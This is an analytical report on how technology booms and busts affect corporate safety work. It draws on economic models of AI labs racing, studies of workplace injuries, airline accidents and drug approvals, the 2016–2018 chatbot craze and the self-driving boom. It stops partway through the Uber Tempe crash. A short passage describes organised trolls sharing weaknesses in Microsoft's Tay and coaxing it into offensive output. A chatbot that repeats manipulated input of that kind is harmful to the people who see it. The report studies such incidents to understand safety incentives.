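So far $L$ has stayed at 100 while $V$ has risen. If $L$ instead rises in proportion to $V$, the ratio $L/V$ is constant, and so is the share of its budget that the firm spends on reliability. With $L$ equal to $V$, that share is 23 percent at every stage, while the amount spent rises from 1.2 to 9.2. Similarly, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a lab that gives safety a constant 5 percent of its computing power. After six months the lab devotes twice as much computing power to safety, because its total has doubled.

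Whether a boom lowers the share spent on safety therefore depends on whether a firm's own losses keep pace with the value of launching. With reliability problems, they often should. If ten times as many people use a shop's chatbot that invents refund policies, it will annoy ten times as many people. Trout concludes that market pressure generally disciplines firms better when the victims are their customers, although it weakens when customers can't judge how safe a product is.

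When a firm harms outsiders, its own losses depend heavily on the law. Anderson gives the example of cash machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks did. Spending is therefore an unreliable measure of safety.

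Suppose the law caps the fine for a certain kind of harm at $10 million. The fine might deter a company that expects to earn $20 million from a launch, but it will hardly affect one that expects to earn $2 billion. Here $L$ is fixed while $V$ rises, as in the table.

By contrast, a disaster large enough to destroy the firm costs the owners whatever the firm is worth. That value rises in a boom, so their losses may roughly keep pace with $V$. But they can't lose more than that, however many people the disaster harms. The safety share might then hold steady through the boom but always be too low.

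### What the example leaves out

The firm in the example has no rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for market leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab will accept a month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much risk as the three labs would require if they acted together. Competition for leadership accounts for about nine-tenths of this requirement. That large share is partly built into the model, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would put half their computing power into capability research.

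Rivalry can also undo some of the benefit of safety spending. In Gan's model, when every lab had to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing became less dangerous, so the labs raised the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent and left nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75 percent to about 54 percent, still far above the 6 percent that the labs could have achieved by agreeing on a slower pace. These percentages are illustrative, and the labs' payoffs ignore revenue from customers, which makes it too easy for them to take computing power from users, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

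The example also counts only the firm's own losses. If a failure cost society 1,000 instead of the 100 it costs the firm, the best share for society at $V = 400$ would be 32 percent, but the firm would still choose 9 percent. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what people would pay to avoid danger from AI, using the value of about $10 million that American policymakers put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual income per head in the United States.

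Some reliability work also improves the product, but the example counts every dollar spent on reliability as a dollar taken from the product. Jensen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. If half of each reliability dollar also improved the product, the firm would raise its reliability share from 9 to 16 percent at $V = 400$, and from 23 to 30 percent at $V = 100$. It would be safer at both values, but the boom would still lower its reliability share by 14 percentage points.

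## What do other industries show about safety in good times and bad?

Theory can't settle whether a boom makes firms more or less careful, and few AI companies publish their safety budgets. But governments have counted factory injuries, airline crashes and dangerous drugs for decades. Those records show what happened to safety when money was short and, less often, when it was plentiful.

### Does money follow attention?

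Hype can change safety budgets only if swings in publicity change what companies do. Stationary fuel cells, which supply buildings with electricity and heat, are a useful test. In 2001 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German newspaper, printed 120 articles on fuel cells, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. Expectations then fell sharply, but innovation in stationary fuel cells continued largely as before.

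Two things seem to have protected fuel cell work. People still believed in the broader case for new ways of supplying energy after they lost faith in the forecasts for fuel cells. The boom had also left behind commitments that didn't depend on press coverage, such as the extra €2.8 billion that the European Union assigned to hydrogen and fuel cell projects for 2005 to 2015.

Attention still affected the pace and direction of innovation, according to *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012). An organisation's sensitivity to the hype depended on how the technology fitted its strategy, how much it needed outsiders' approval, and its role in the field. A startup that makes only fuel cells and depends on investors' goodwill would presumably suffer more when the hype fades than a large manufacturer for which they are a side project.

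The wider hydrogen field fared worse and struggled to get research money after ten years of hype, especially from private sources, according to Bakker and Budde's *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) finds that most of the damage occurred where high hopes had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. A safety team with a five-year budget should therefore be less exposed to a collapse in publicity than one that has to ask for money every year.

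### What investors fund in a hot market

Venture capital reacts to booms faster than governments or large manufacturers do. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American startups that raised their first money between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes by the end of 2010. It classified each quarter as having more or less funding activity than usual.

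| | First funded in a more active quarter | First funded in a less active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding (firms that went public) | 6.5 | 5.4 |

These raw figures mix industries and years. After adjusting for these differences, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimated that being funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile of activity) rather than a fairly quiet one (the 25th) raised a startup's chance of failure from 20 to 35 percent. It also raised the startup's value by about $54 million if it went public. The link with failure shrank by more than half when they excluded startups funded in the dot-com years of 1998 to 2000, but it did not disappear.

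Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested whether busy quarters might simply be times when inventors have riskier ideas. They looked at how much money was raised by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and university endowments tend to increase their investments in buyout and venture funds together, so a good fundraising year for buyout funds brings venture capitalists more money whether or not startups have better ideas. Startups funded after such years also failed more often and were worth more if they succeeded. This suggests that plentiful money itself leads investors to take bigger risks, assuming that buyout fundraising doesn't predict how risky new inventions will be two years later.

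The bigger risks may well have paid off. Multiplying the share of startups that went public by the average value of those that did gives about $38 million per startup funded in active quarters and $26 million in quiet ones. This estimate ignores acquisitions and the possibility that stock markets overvalued the successes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that hot markets just fund bad companies.

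None of this measures safety, since most startups that fail harm only their investors and staff. But startups that are likely to fail have less reason to be careful, and new kinds of products are harder to test. *How Firm Innovativeness and Unexpected Product Reliability Failures Affect Profitability*, which uses warranty data from 482 firms between 2003 and 2013, argues that innovation makes a product's reliability more uncertain.

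Recessions have roughly the opposite effect. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) analysed 2.68 million American patents and found that the number of early-stage venture deals fell by about 30 percent in recessions, while late-stage deals barely changed. In normal times, about 3 percent of patents from early-stage startups were among the most cited 1 percent, compared with about 2 percent in recessions.

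Howell and colleagues found no sign that individual firms became less inventive. Investors seem instead to have backed less inventive new companies while supporting those they had already invested in. Startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession also seemed to escape the decline. If the same is true of AI, a bust would first hurt new companies, including any that sell safety tools, and might not reach developers that had raised plenty of money at the peak. However, a recession affects the whole economy, and Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* that venture capital booms are related to ordinary business cycles but distinct from them.

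### Debt and workplace injuries

The best evidence on money and safety concerns workplace injuries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 American firms from 2002 to 2009. This gave them 43,721 observations, each covering one workplace in one year. They counted injuries because companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so their results can't show whether the share of spending that goes to safety or the amount matters more.

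Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a firm's debt rose by about 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were 5.6 percent higher relative to the average, and injuries that kept people off work were 6.5 percent higher. They compared each workplace with itself at different times, so the result doesn't just reflect dangerous industries borrowing more. Injuries rose after debt did, not before, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing. But they cautioned against treating this part of their work as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

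They therefore looked at three events that changed some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Firms affected | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary American tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Firms with foreign profits | Up |
| The credit crisis that began in 2007 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due | Down |
| Large swings in oil prices from 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | Up or down with the price |

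In all three cases, more cash broadly went with fewer injuries, as they expected. The effect was stronger in firms with more debt. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut a firm's injury rate by roughly 8 to 12 percent. The oil test is weak on its own because it covered only 150 workplaces at 19 firms, but it is hard to think of one hidden cause that would produce the same pattern in all three cases.

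Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits are slow and hard to prove. They cite an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, who found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of safety rules. That study was small and didn't compare each firm with itself over time. Its result could be compatible with Cohn and Wardlaw's, because a firm short of money might keep up the precautions that inspectors check and cut the others.

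Besides a lack of cash, pressure from lenders may also harm safety. Lenders often make a borrower promise to keep its finances within certain limits, and they gain power over the firm if it breaks that promise. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) concludes that workplaces become less safe after a firm breaks such a promise, because lenders press it to cut costs. Earlier research had mostly stressed the benefits of lenders monitoring managers.

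### Airline accidents and product recalls

Airline passengers know much less about maintenance than workers know about the dangers of their own jobs, so their position is closer to that of people who use AI systems. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. If an airline's operating margin rose by one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points), its expected accident rate fell by 7.4 percent the next year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

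The link between profits and safety grew stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which is evidence that it doesn't arise just because good managers are good at both. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggested that big airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, may watch them more closely.

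The record is less clear when a boom or bust changes the profits of a whole industry at once. Aggregate figures for American airlines from 1955 to 1986 gave no evidence that industry-wide profits affected accident rates, but accidents are so rare that such a test could easily miss a real effect.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found a similar pattern in product recalls. Firms that had more debt, or were closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall a product, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Firms with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, since a careful firm may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. But a firm short of money has good reason to avoid an expensive recall, so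 if anything, recall counts probably understate the effect.

### Pressure on firms that aren't poor

Even a firm with plenty of money can cut corners if its investors expect a lot of it. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared firms that met or just beat stock market analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to an article republished by Metroforensics (2017), the sample covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011.

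OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that barely met their financial targets, compared with one in 27 at other firms, a difference of about 12 percent. Firms that missed their targets had lower injury rates than firms that barely met them, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. A firm close to its target can reach it by making people work faster or by spending less on training, and Caskey and Ozel found signs of both.

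*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes three conditions that weakened the link between earnings expectations and injuries: strong unions, state laws that made injuries more expensive for employers, and a large amount of government work, which firms with poor safety records can lose. This supports the idea that a firm's ability to resist pressure depends on how much it would lose from an accident. Injury rates have also fallen after private equity investors bought companies, perhaps because managers no longer had to please analysts.

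Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University, found something similar among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were most likely to have an accident when their profits were close to their goal. For every 10 percent that profits fell below or rose above the goal, the chance of an accident was 7 percent lower. Madsen thought managers take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without noticing.

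This appears to conflict with Rose's result, because airlines doing much worse than usual were among the safest. The two studies cover different periods, and Rose measured an airline's profitability while Madsen measured its distance from its goal, so both could be partly right. But Madsen's finding is a reason to doubt that a bust always makes firms more dangerous.

Investors' attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, particularly if their governance was weak or few workers in the industry belonged to unions. Their managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. A boom brings more scrutiny and higher targets, and these studies suggest that scrutiny improves safety while higher targets harm it.

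### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The clearest evidence on haste comes from drug regulation. In 1992 Congress set deadlines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs, and funded faster reviews with fees from drug companies. In 1997 it shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept the 6-month deadline for priority drugs.

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker of Harvard examined approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Carpenter told Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. They were also two to seven times as likely to receive the agency's most serious warning label.

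These effects are far larger than those in the studies of debt or profits, but more contested. The FDA disputed the analysis and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* Difficult applications may also take longer to review, so some of the drugs approved just before the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. And a regulator facing a legal deadline isn't the same as a company racing a competitor. Still, the study is a useful warning that a bigger budget may not make up for lost time.

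### Why plenty is harder to judge than scarcity

Most of these studies look at firms that were short of money, and most of those find that safety suffered. There is much less evidence on firms with plenty of money, but some of it is encouraging. When the 2004 tax cut gave firms a windfall, their workplaces became safer.

But a windfall differs from a boom, because firms that brought home foreign profits got extra cash without any new reason to hurry or any new excitement about their products. The FDA's reviewers had to hurry, although money wasn't the problem. An AI boom brings both extra money and pressure to hurry, and none of these studies measured the two together. Adding up their separate effects would be guesswork, because one study counted sprains and fractures and the other counted withdrawn drugs.

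The studies of debt and profits also mostly compare a firm with itself, which helps isolate the effect of money but leaves out firms that a boom creates. Suppose an industry has 100,000 machines in use and 100 accidents a year. A boom makes the established firms richer, and their accidents fall to 90 a year on the same number of machines. Startups add 50,000 machines with twice the original accident rate, and have 100 accidents a year. The industry now has 190 accidents a year, and its accident rate has risen by 27 percent, although the established firms became safer.

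This example is invented, and nobody has shown that startups funded in hot markets have more accidents. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's results make it plausible that a boom changes which firms exist as well as how they behave. A study of only established firms would miss the change in which firms exist.

### How far this applies to AI

The first difficulty is that very few companies build the most capable AI systems. Rose had 726 observations, each covering one airline in one year and averaging 1.3 accidents, and the main estimate still fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Following three AI developers for five years would give 15 observations, and probably few accidents of the kind that matter most, so even a large effect of funding on safety could go undetected.

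In Rose's study, the safety of the largest airlines did not clearly depend on their profits. The leading AI developers are large too, but if the FAA's inspections explain that result, it may not apply to them, because AI companies face much lighter inspection than airlines do.

The second difficulty is that the damage from cutting long-term AI safety research would take much longer to show up in accident figures. Cohn and Wardlaw found that debt affected injuries over the following two years or so. A firm that stops maintaining its forklifts will soon see the consequences, but one that cancels research on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet may see none for a decade. That makes long-term research easier to cut than the safety work in these studies. The fuel cell case is more hopeful, since it shows that long-term work can outlast a collapse in expectations if somebody has committed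 to funding it.

The most important difference is that AI can harm people outside the company. An injured worker can demand higher pay, join a union or leave, and the firm loses output. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a firm's value was 6.1 percent lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate, yet firms under financial pressure still let injuries rise. Someone harmed by a stranger's use of a chatbot cannot put the same pressure on the company that built it, so safety work that protects outsiders may be the first work cut when money or time is short. But companies may spend so little on protecting outsiders in ordinary times that a boom or a bust makes little difference.

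## What happened to reliability work in the chatbot boom of 2016 to 2018?

Chatbots, programs that people talk to by typing, became a craze and fell out of fashion within about three years. Companies left a fair record of what they changed when their bots disappointed people, but not of what the changes cost, and no data series tracks spending on reliability for those years. The record can therefore show a change in the kind of work companies did, but not in the amount.

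### The rush to build bots

Conversational programs go back to ELIZA in the 1960s, but the commercial craze began in August 2015, when Facebook announced M, an assistant in its Messenger app that would buy things, arrange travel and book restaurants. Within months, according to Grudin's *ChatGPT and Chat History* (2023), Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the messaging company LINE had all launched tools for building chatbots. In 2016, Google Now, Google's older assistant, became Google Assistant. That year Gartner, whose forecasts Grudin calls "hopelessly exaggerated", predicted that 80 percent of new business applications would use chatbots by 2020.

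Facebook opened Messenger to outside developers on 12 April 2016 and released growth figures over the next three years. Engadget's *Facebook Messenger chief admits bot launch was 'overhyped'* (2016) reported an early bot count, and Facebook's staff gave later counts in Larionov's *Messenger Platform 2.0 Debuts at F8* (2017), Marcus's *F8 2018* (2018) and Helwick's *Messenger at F8 2019* (2019). The 2017 message count is from Axios' *Facebook Messenger gets extra shot of AI*.

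| Date | Bots on Messenger | Monthly messages between people and businesses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Over 30,000 | No figure |
| April 2017 | Over 100,000 | 2 billion |
| May 2018 | Over 300,000 | Over 8 billion |
| April 2019 | No figure | Over 20 billion |

The message counts are weak evidence about the bots, because people working for the businesses wrote many of the replies. Axios reported that more than 20 million businesses were responding to messages when Messenger had only 100,000 bots. The bot counts are doubtful too. Marcus called the 300,000 bots "active", while VentureBeat's *Facebook Messenger passes 300,000 bots* gave 300,000 as the number developers had created.

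Estimates of total chatbot funding differ by a factor of about 170. VentureBeat's *3 challenges facing enterprise chatbot developers looking for investors* put the total at just over $140 million in six years, more than 60 percent of it in 2015 and 2016. The Next Web's *The $24 billion chatbot industry sucks because it needs better AI* (2018) put it at over $24 billion by 2017. Neither article explains what it counted. Both describe a rush of investment, and The Next Web called chatbot funding "desolate" by July 2018.

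### Tay and its successor

Three weeks before Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on social media. Tay's replies repeated words and phrases from the messages it received. Organised trolls shared the weaknesses they found in its defences and soon had it producing offensive messages. Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours.

Microsoft had built defences into Tay, but evidently hadn't tested them against people as determined as the trolls. Cleverbot, an older chatbot, also said offensive things when people coaxed it, but it never made headlines. Grudin's explanation is that the risk grows with the company's prominence. If so, a boom makes the same flaw more damaging, which gives a famous firm a reason to test more.

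Microsoft did more to protect its next English-speaking chatbot, Zo. Its staff maintained growing lists of insults and their disguised spellings, added filters that learned from examples, and monitored the service around the clock. They detected organised attacks quickly, though defeating them took many hours. This is the clearest case in the period of a public failure leading to more safety work. But Zo was expensive to maintain, and Microsoft never found a way to earn money from it. The company retired Zo after two and a half years and more than 100 million exchanges, so the protections lasted only as long as it was willing to fund an unprofitable product.

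### Why Facebook's bots failed

Facebook gave developers two weeks to build the first Messenger bots, in time for its developer conference. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, admitted that September that the platform had been "really overhyped" and that its early quality wasn't good enough to replace ordinary apps. Facebook reviewed bots before approving them, according to *How To Build Bots for Messenger* (Rosenberg, 2016), but two weeks left developers little time to test a bot with strangers and fix the problems they found.

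In February 2017 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the bots could handle only about 30 percent of requests without human help. According to Dice's *Bots*, this figure came from testing. The claim changed as others repeated it. Netimperative wrote that 70 percent of chatbot interactions had failed, and six years later Grudin wrote that 70 percent of Messenger chatbots reportedly couldn't answer simple questions. The original figure didn't measure how well customers were served, because a bot could pass a difficult question to a person who answered it well.

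Small errors add up quickly in a conversation. Grudin puts a typical exchange with a task-focused chatbot at three to seven turns. Suppose a bot understands each message 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will get through five messages without a mistake with probability

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If it understands 98 percent of messages, the figure rises to about 90 percent. A bot that seems fairly good on individual messages can therefore fail most of its customers.

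M avoided such failures by using people. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the software proposed a reply, and a contractor either sent it or wrote a better one. Either way, the system gained an example to learn from. Facebook hoped M would rarely need the contractors after enough corrections.

That never happened, because there were too many exceptions to the routine cases. M served about 2,000 people in the United States, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), while Messenger had 1.2 billion users. Serving them all the same way would have taken roughly 600,000 times as many contractors. Facebook wouldn't say how many it employed, but even if it had only ten, it would have needed about six million. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018.

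Facebook's M was an unusual reliability failure because its replies were checked more than those of most chatbots. The small trial served its purpose by showing Facebook, before a billion people came to depend on M, that it couldn't automate the service.

M is also the best evidence of distortion in this boom. By April 2016 Facebook had been running it for months, with contractors checking the replies, so it had good reason to doubt that outside developers could build dependable bots in two weeks. A careful manager with that evidence would probably have allowed more time. But Facebook may have understood the risk and judged that bad early bots were acceptable if they helped attract developers. Marcus compared them with the first apps and websites, which had also been poor.

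### Buttons, menus and human backup

In early 2017 Facebook reportedly began training its bots to handle a narrower range of requests. That March, a revised version of Messenger gave bots a permanent menu and let developers switch off typing altogether. The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) quotes Syd Lawrence, whose company builds such bots, as saying "No one wants to talk to a chatbot." Opus Research's *The New M* (2017) describes the same retreat across the industry, with companies avoiding frustration by "sticking to interactions that work well".

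Buttons make the arithmetic above much more favorable, since a bot can hardly misunderstand one. Rosenberg had already argued before the bust, in his April 2016 launch post, that people prefer tapping buttons to learning how to talk to a bot, and the post offered developers button templates. Disappointment seems to have persuaded developers to use them.

The other changes of 2017 differ in how far they count as reliability work.

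| Change | What it did | Reliability work? |
|---|---|---|
| Menus and scripted replies | Removed most chances for misunderstanding | Yes, mainly by giving the bot an easier task |
| Passing a conversation between operators | Let another service or a person take over | Partly; it also let firms combine several services in one bot |
| Statistics on users who blocked, deleted or reported a bot | Gave developers a sign of annoyance | Yes, but annoyance is a poor measure of whether the bot understood |
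| ParlAI, Facebook's software for dialogue research | Let researchers test programs on paid online workers | Yes, though for research systems as much as for products |
| Voice assistants such as Alexa | Moved conversation to speakers and phones | Mostly capability and deployment work |

Facebook introduced the hand-over protocol, its tool for passing conversations, in April 2017, at first only for selected businesses. Larionov's example was a shop whose sales bot and customer support ran separately. Human backup was older than the protocol. The head of BeSpoke, a chatbot company, told Hospitality Net that its staff had answered questions in the early days in case the bot failed, and stopped once the company had enough data to automate the most important answers.

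Grudin writes that voice assistants' abilities levelled off after a few years and that the expected revenue never came, with Alexa making large losses. Investors in AI as a whole hardly reacted to the chatbots' troubles. They backed 1,028 AI startups in 2018, up from 291 in 2013, according to PitchBook figures in Lashinsky (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers who left chatbots could therefore move to other AI work more easily than they could have in a general AI bust.

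M's contractors may have moved to content moderation, a different kind of safety work. Facebook promised them new roles while it was adding 4,000 content moderators to its existing 3,500. BuzzFeed News didn't report how many took those jobs, and the hiring had more to do with Facebook's scandals over fake news and violent content than with chatbots.

### Did disappointment make chatbots reliable?

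There is some evidence that reliability work continued. Facebook improved its platform, and some companies kept their bots and staffed them properly. *Organizational Factors Affecting Successful Implementation of Chatbots for Customer Service* reports interviews with 14 people at six organisations that had introduced such bots within the previous three years. The interviewees considered work organisation, resources and performance measures important, among other things. Those are signs of continuing maintenance, but a study of successful chatbots can't show how many other organisations reacted to failure in the same way.

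Many companies simply gave up on chatbots. The clothing retailer Everlane, one of Messenger's first partners, went back to email, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*. Digit, a savings app, had put all its efforts into a conversational interface, but about a year later its chief executive was moving the company away from chatbots. The bots that remained after 2018 may look more dependable partly because the bad ones had gone.

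Grudin also describes three chatbots that closed even though they suited their tasks perfectly and worked well. An airline retired its check-in assistant because of the volume of sexual abuse users typed into it. Another bot gained customers too slowly to pay for its team. The third team spent years removing the need for human help with a single task, then found the market too small. Reliability was not enough to keep a bot running, which weakens the incentive to pay for reliability work.

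Grudin also describes a customer who had built a bot to replace low-paid staff and was unhappy to learn that it would need human backup and highly paid engineers. These expenses can make a bot unprofitable for a small firm. Suppose a firm has ten clerks who cost $40,000 each, and a bot handles 30 percent of their work. The bot saves $120,000 a year, but an engineer to maintain it costs $150,000, so the firm loses $30,000. A firm with 100 clerks saves $1.2 million and can easily afford the same engineer. Equally disappointed firms might therefore act differently, with large ones repairing their bots and small ones dropping them.

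A bust can also leave developers without the information they need to fix their products. MarTech's *Inside chatbots' year of growing pains* reports the complaint that messaging apps hadn't promoted bots enough, so few people used them and their makers got too little feedback to improve them. In a November 2016 survey, about 78 percent of American adults hadn't heard of chatbots.

The timing is also a problem for the claim. Human review, buttons and Zo's filters all either predate the disappointment of 2017 or came from a particular failure during the boom. The bust was also uneven. Sanwal (2019), in *a robot has died*, found that news coverage of chatbots and mentions on company earnings calls had declined while patent activity held steady. Disappointment probably pushed some companies towards simpler and more dependable bots, but it drove others out of the market before they had fixed anything.

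### What language models inherited

Some of the old practices reappeared in chatbots built on language models. M's contractors approved or rewrote its replies, and the system learned from their choices. Training on human feedback is similar, although raters usually compare finished answers instead of checking each one before a customer sees it. The newer chatbots also use filters and monitoring, as Zo did. Microsoft, which ran Tay and Zo, later released Bing AI Chat, and Grudin wrote in 2023 that reducing risk was already a visible cost for Bing and for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. These similarities don't prove that the newer chatbots inherited the practices directly, since any company whose product attracts trolls would probably adopt filters on its own.

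Some people and companies carried their experience into later work. Hugging Face began with a chatbot that tried to detect users' emotions, then dropped it and turned to tools for building machine learning applications. But many lessons never spread, because companies rarely discuss their failed chatbots in public. Students kept bringing Grudin plans for new chatbots, and a bot that he and his team built in 2018 failed. As late as 2021, Janssen, Grützner and Breitner wrote in *Why do Chatbots fail?* that little was known about why chatbots failed in practice.

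Language models also undid the main fix of 2017, which was to narrow the bot's task. They accept almost any request, and people expect accurate answers from them, which they did not expect from earlier bots built for open-ended conversation. When Zo had no answer, it could change the subject, and a customer-service bot could pass the question to a person. A language model will often give a confident but wrong answer instead.

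Failures are harder to count when a chatbot gives fluent wrong answers. When an old bot couldn't match a message to its script, it fell back on a stock reply or a human, and its owner could log each occasion. A fluent wrong answer isn't logged this way, so a company that judged its new chatbot by how rarely it used these fallbacks could mistake a rise in undetected errors for an improvement.

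## Did the autonomous-vehicle boom and bust weaken safety work?

A car crash is harder to miss than a chatbot's wrong answer. Police attend it, insurers pay for it, and since June 2021 companies in the United States have had to report crashes involving their self-driving cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The self-driving industry has gone through a boom, a bust and a second boom in about ten years. Its companies rarely publish their safety budgets, but outsiders can see when investment rose and fell and who was hurt in crashes.

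### Ten years of money and promises

Gartner put autonomous vehicles at the peak of its 2016 chart of emerging technologies, already starting to descend towards the trough. According to Analytics India Magazine, it also changed its forecast for mainstream adoption from 5–10 years away to more than 10. Venture investment still grew. Cottonwood's *The most active VC investors in autonomous vehicle tech* (2018) puts it at about $626 million in 2016 and more than $4 billion in 2017.

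The table shows each year's funding alongside the launches that firms had promised by the end of that year. The later funding figures come from Free Writings (2021) for 2020, CryptoRank (reposting Crunchbase data) for 2021, the consultancy Oliver Wyman for 2022 and 2023, and Geurkink (2025), in *Q4 2024 Mobility Tech VC Trends*, for 2024. The totals for all transport startups, including makers of electric cars and scooters, also come from Geurkink. The promises come from Quartz (2019), IMD's *Silicon Valley is winning the race to build the first driverless cars* and Fortune (2018).

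| Year | Self-driving | All transport startups | Launches promised by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | $25.6 billion | – |
| 2016 | $0.6 billion | $38.3 billion | – |
| 2017 | Over $4 billion | $35.3 billion | Tesla: a hands-free drive from New York to Los Angeles |
| 2018 | – | $58.7 billion | Uber: a self-driving car service in Arizona |
| 2019 | – | $60.9 billion | General Motors: a mass-produced car with no steering wheel |
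| 2020 | $7.3 billion | $50.9 billion | Renault-Nissan: self-driving cars |
| 2021 | $12.7 billion | $94.0 billion | Ford: cars with no steering wheel or pedals; Lyft: self-driving cars for most rides |
| 2022 | $9.2 billion | $42.6 billion | – |
| 2023 | $7.0 billion | $26.5 billion | – |
| 2024 | $10.8 billion | $27.2 billion | – |

Each of these dates passed without the launch. The funding figures are rough because each firm counts differently. For 2023, Oliver Wyman gives $7 billion, while Geurkink's growth rate for 2024 implies only about $2.8 billion. *The self-driving car investment crash, in one handy chart* cites an estimate by the investment firm F-Prime Capital that funding fell by nearly 60 percent in 2022, a much steeper drop than the table shows. Near the peak, investors were making larger deals, mostly with later-stage companies (Royse, 2021, *The State of Investment of Autonomous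 Vehicles*).

Investment peaked about five years after Gartner placed the technology at the peak of its hype cycle, and after firms had already missed several of their own deadlines. The recovery in 2024 was narrow, with more than half of that year's money going to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, while the number of deals fell by 22 percent. Global Venturing found that funding was becoming scarce for all but the leading few firms.

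### Uber's crash in Tempe

The boom's clearest safety failure happened at Uber. Fortune (2018) quoted an industry observer who expected only "a select few" companies to survive and thought being first would win customers' trust. Uber had its own reason to hurry, since it was losing enormous amounts of money and hoped to stop paying drivers.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact.

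| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver would now be able to notice her |
| 1.2 | The software concludes that a collision is imminent, and holds back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, but the software does not brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash |
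| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers.

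Uber's engineers had limited the car's braking to 0.71 g, or about 7 metres per second squared, and told it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash it couldn't avoid. A rough calculation shows what that decision cost. When the software saw the collision coming, the car was about 22 metres away and moving at about 19 metres per second. If it had braked at its own limit immediately, it would have hit Herzberg at

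$$\sqrt{19^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 7 \text{ metres per second}$$

That is about 16 mph, a speed that most pedestrians survive.

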